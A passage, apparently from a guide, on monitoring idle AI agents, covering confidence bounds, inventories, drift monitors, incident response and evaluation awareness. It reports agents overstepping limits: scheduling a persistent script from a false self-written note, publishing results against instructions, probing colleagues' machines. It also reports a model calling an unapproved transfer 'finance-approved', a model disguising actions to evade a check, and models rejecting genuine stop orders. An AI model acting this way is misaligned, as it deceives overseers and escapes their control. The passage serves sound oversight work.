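p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

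In Szeider's experiment, no agent asked for more capabilities in 180 cycles. If the cycles were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such requests would be 3/180, or about 1.7% per cycle. At that rate, an agent that wakes 48 times a day would make an average of 0.8 requests a day, so the experiment doesn't rule out a request on most days.

The cycles were not independent, because each began with the messages and notes from the one before. It is safer to count the 18 runs, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 15% per run. For any single model, with three runs, the bound is 63%. Ten cycles on a 30-minute heartbeat would last five hours.

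*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Szeider's agents had no way to take money or computing power, so the fact that they took none is no evidence that they would have held back if they could have taken some.

Suppose an owner wants 95% confidence that an agent causes less than one event a month. At 48 wake-ups a day, a month has 1,440 wake-ups, so the owner needs 4,320 independent wake-ups without an event. One agent would take 90 days to produce them. Ninety copies could produce them in a day, but they would show only how an agent behaves on its first day, before anything has had time to build up.

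### Comparing what the agent holds before and after

Once the agent is in service, the basic check is an inventory at the start and end of each idle period. It covers accounts, permissions, spending, scheduled jobs, stored data and running programs. Someone then traces every difference between the two inventories to an authorisation.

Each entry should come from the system that holds the item, such as the bank for spending or the operating system for running programs. The agent's own report isn't reliable enough. In one run by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a model described a transfer it had made without approval as "finance-approved". The agent's logs may not be reliable either. Ge (2026) found in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that OpenClaw kept its log in a folder that a compromised agent could alter or empty. An operator can avoid this by sending a copy of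 the log to a machine that the agent cannot reach.

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant finishes its last request at 15:20 on Friday and receives the next at 9:10 on Monday. It wakes four times in between.

| | Friday 15:20 | Monday 9:10 | Authorisation for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| Permissions | Read-only login | Read-only login and a client's shared folder | None from the firm |
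| Spending this month | $0 | $15 | The office manager approved the translation service |
| Scheduled jobs | 1 | 2 | None |
| Stored data | 31 notes | 32 notes and a script | The policy allows 40 notes but does not mention scripts |
| Running programs | 2 | 3 | None |

The $15 charge matches an approval, so it needs no further attention. A client gave the firm's mailbox access to the shared folder, so the agent got access without doing anything. The office manager still has to decide whether the agent should keep that access.

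The scheduled job, the script and the extra program are one finding. On Friday at 16:00, the agent tidied its notes and added a new one, "The office manager wants the inbox checked overnight." The manager had asked for this only once, the previous Tuesday, while waiting for a particular client. At 17:00, the agent acted on the note. It wrote a script to check the mailbox every ten minutes and scheduled it to run all weekend.

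This is acquisition, because the agent now has a program that keeps running while the model is inactive. The script did very little, since its login expired after 15 minutes, but it could have started working again if someone had later extended the login. The inventory also shows a gap in the policy's enforcement, because the software correctly stopped the model after ten minutes but didn't stop the programs the model had started.

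Software can detect the new note without understanding it. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for OpenClaw that stores a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each of the agent's main configuration files. If a file changes, so does its hash. But a stored item can be intact and still be wrong, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Nobody had tampered with the note about the inbox, but it was false, and only someone who knew what the manager had asked for could tell.

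An inventory also misses anything that came and went between the two counts, such as a login session that the agent opened and closed. It does not include effects on other people, such as a message the agent sent or a meeting room it booked. The operator needs the log to find both.

### Why checks on single actions miss gradual accumulation

Every step in the example could have passed a check. The policy allowed the agent to write notes, and the sandbox allowed it to write and run scripts. *SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines a run of actions a₁ to a_T as drifting if each action is safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. In its example, an agent reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is normal, but together they can leak the passwords.

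Accumulation is a simpler case. If an agent leaves another login open every night, a limit on new items per wake-up misses the buildup, but a running total would catch it. Comparing each inventory with the list the owner first approved, as well as with the previous inventory, would also catch it.

A total won't catch a dangerous combination of a few items, so the operator also needs a monitor that reviews the agent's *trajectory*, the whole sequence of its actions over a period. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks changes, or drift, in an agent's role, its goal and the evidence it relies on. With the two larger of the three models tested, the monitor scored above 93% on every benchmark, using a measure that combines how much drift it caught with how many of its alarms were right. It also left at least 95.8% of harmless runs unflagged.

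A monitor for an idle agent needs its own record covering all of the agent's wake-ups. If each wake-up starts a fresh session and the monitor also starts afresh, it will not connect a false note in one session with a script in another.

*ClawKeeper* monitors an agent with a second agent, which receives the first one's messages and tool calls as they happen and can make it pause and ask the user before continuing. The first agent can't uninstall the second. Liu and colleagues note that running both on one machine uses about as much computing power as two copies of OpenClaw, which is a lot for an agent that mostly finds nothing to do.

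### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the most detailed account of a developer adding this kind of monitor. It concerns an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The incidents it reports all happened during assigned tasks, so they are evidence about monitoring, not idle behaviour.

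During limited use inside OpenAI, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it published results on a public site despite instructions to use only an internal channel. In another, after an automated check blocked one of its attempts, it disguised what it was doing to avoid detection by the check. OpenAI writes that individual steps could look acceptable even when the company would not have approved the outcome.

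OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because it had found that models tended to lose track of them, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor reads the trajectory as it develops, looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the work continue.

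To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, though OpenAI gives no percentage. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. A replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's output is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

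In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, then started exploring other machines that belonged to its user and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. This case matters more for idle agents than its severity suggests. During a task, the behaviour may be only a detour, but an idle agent that repeated it every night could gradually widen its access, which is what an owner most needs a monitor to catch.

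OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

### Responding to a finding

When the office manager finds the weekend script, the first step is to pause the agent by stopping its timer, holding incoming events in the queue and ending every program it started. Asking the model to stop may not work. Azarm and colleagues sent models genuine orders to abandon their task, with a code specified in the models' instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these orders, usually because it suspected an impostor. That suspicion would be useful against a real impostor, but it means a pause has to work without the model's agreement. Before changing anything else, the manager should save a copy of the workplace for later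 tests.

The second step is to revoke access. The manager should cancel the login at the service that issued it, because deleting the agent's copy leaves any other copy working. The manager should revoke access to the client's shared folder in the same way if the firm doesn't want the agent to have it.

Next, the manager deletes the script and the scheduled job. An agent that had reserved a machine or started a subscription would have to give these up too, and the firm should tell anyone else affected. After its own incident, AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. It then worked with GitHub, a software-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. It also began checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

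The agent's notes also need correcting, or the agent may start the same job again the next time it wakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that memory can preserve a wrong assumption and that another agent can reuse it. It is better to replace the false note than just delete it, because the manager's original message is still in the history and the next tidying run could misread it in the same way. The new note should say, "The office manager asked for one overnight check last week. That request is finished." The manager should also search for the false version in backups and in the notes of any other agent that shares them.

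Finally, the firm retests the agent by restoring Friday's saved copy in a closed workplace and replaying the weekend, first with the old notes and then with the corrected ones. If the agent schedules the script in 4 of 20 replays with the old notes and in none of 20 with the corrected ones, the correction probably helped. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the agent still schedules the script is 14% per weekend, and lowering it to 5% takes about 60 replays in which the agent never does so.

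A better instruction may also solve only part of the problem. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. With a policy reminder, they still took it in 4 of 18. The firm should therefore also have its software close the sandbox at the end of each wake-up, which stops any leftover program whatever is in the notes.

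### False alarms and reviewers' time

Most wake-ups are harmless, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Ge tested models that compare each action with the agent's task and block those that look malicious. The most precise single model, in the Chinese version of the test, caught 93% of malicious actions and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are malicious, it catches 93 of them but blocks about 317 harmless ones, so only 23% of its alarms are correct. Adding a second model to confirm each alarm raised that share to 33%. These tests used attacks by outsiders, and unauthorised acquisition by an idle agent may be rarer than such attacks.

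The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* would have a similar problem. If it flags 4.2% of harmless runs, and each day of idle time counts as one run, an owner with a single agent gets a false alarm about every 24 days. A company with 200 agents gets about eight a day. If the monitor scores every wake-up separately, even the owner with one agent gets two a day.

Inventories also take time to review. If each of 200 agents produces five differences a day, and software can match 95% of them to an approval or a rule, people still have to trace 50, which takes two and a half hours a day at three minutes each. The company can reduce this time by giving each approval a reference number that appears on the charge or account it covers. Letting agents do less in idle time also leaves fewer differences to explain.

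Filtering saves reviewers' time but can make them miss events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of transcripts that contained another incident. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that passed, which were too many for any team of people to read.

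A small operator can guard against such gaps by reading some unflagged records. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen unflagged wake-ups and finds no problem, the same rule as before gives a loose upper bound of 5% on the share of unflagged wake-ups with problems. This bound does not depend on the filter.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises the closed copy as a test. Idle tests are especially easy to recognise because an office where nobody asks for anything for weeks looks artificial. The tester can make the copy more convincing by including real emails, with private details removed, and by having simulated colleagues keep writing to one another.

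Reading transcripts is not enough to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and acknowledge that they could not detect suspicion the models did not express. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic also examined the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and tests. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

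Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which models that mention being in a test often behave more safely, which would make test results look too good. In AISI's incident, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An idle agent that opens an account because it thinks it is only being tested could reason the same way in a real office.

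Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An inventory is less affected, because a bank statement or a list of running programs doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

It also lets the operator check the test against real use by taking the same inventory in both. Suppose 60 clean test weekends put the upper bound at 5%, and the agent then leaves something unauthorised behind on 3 of its first 10 weekends in service. At a true rate of 5%, that would happen about once in 90 times, so the operator should pause the agent and assume that the test differed from the real office in some way that matters.
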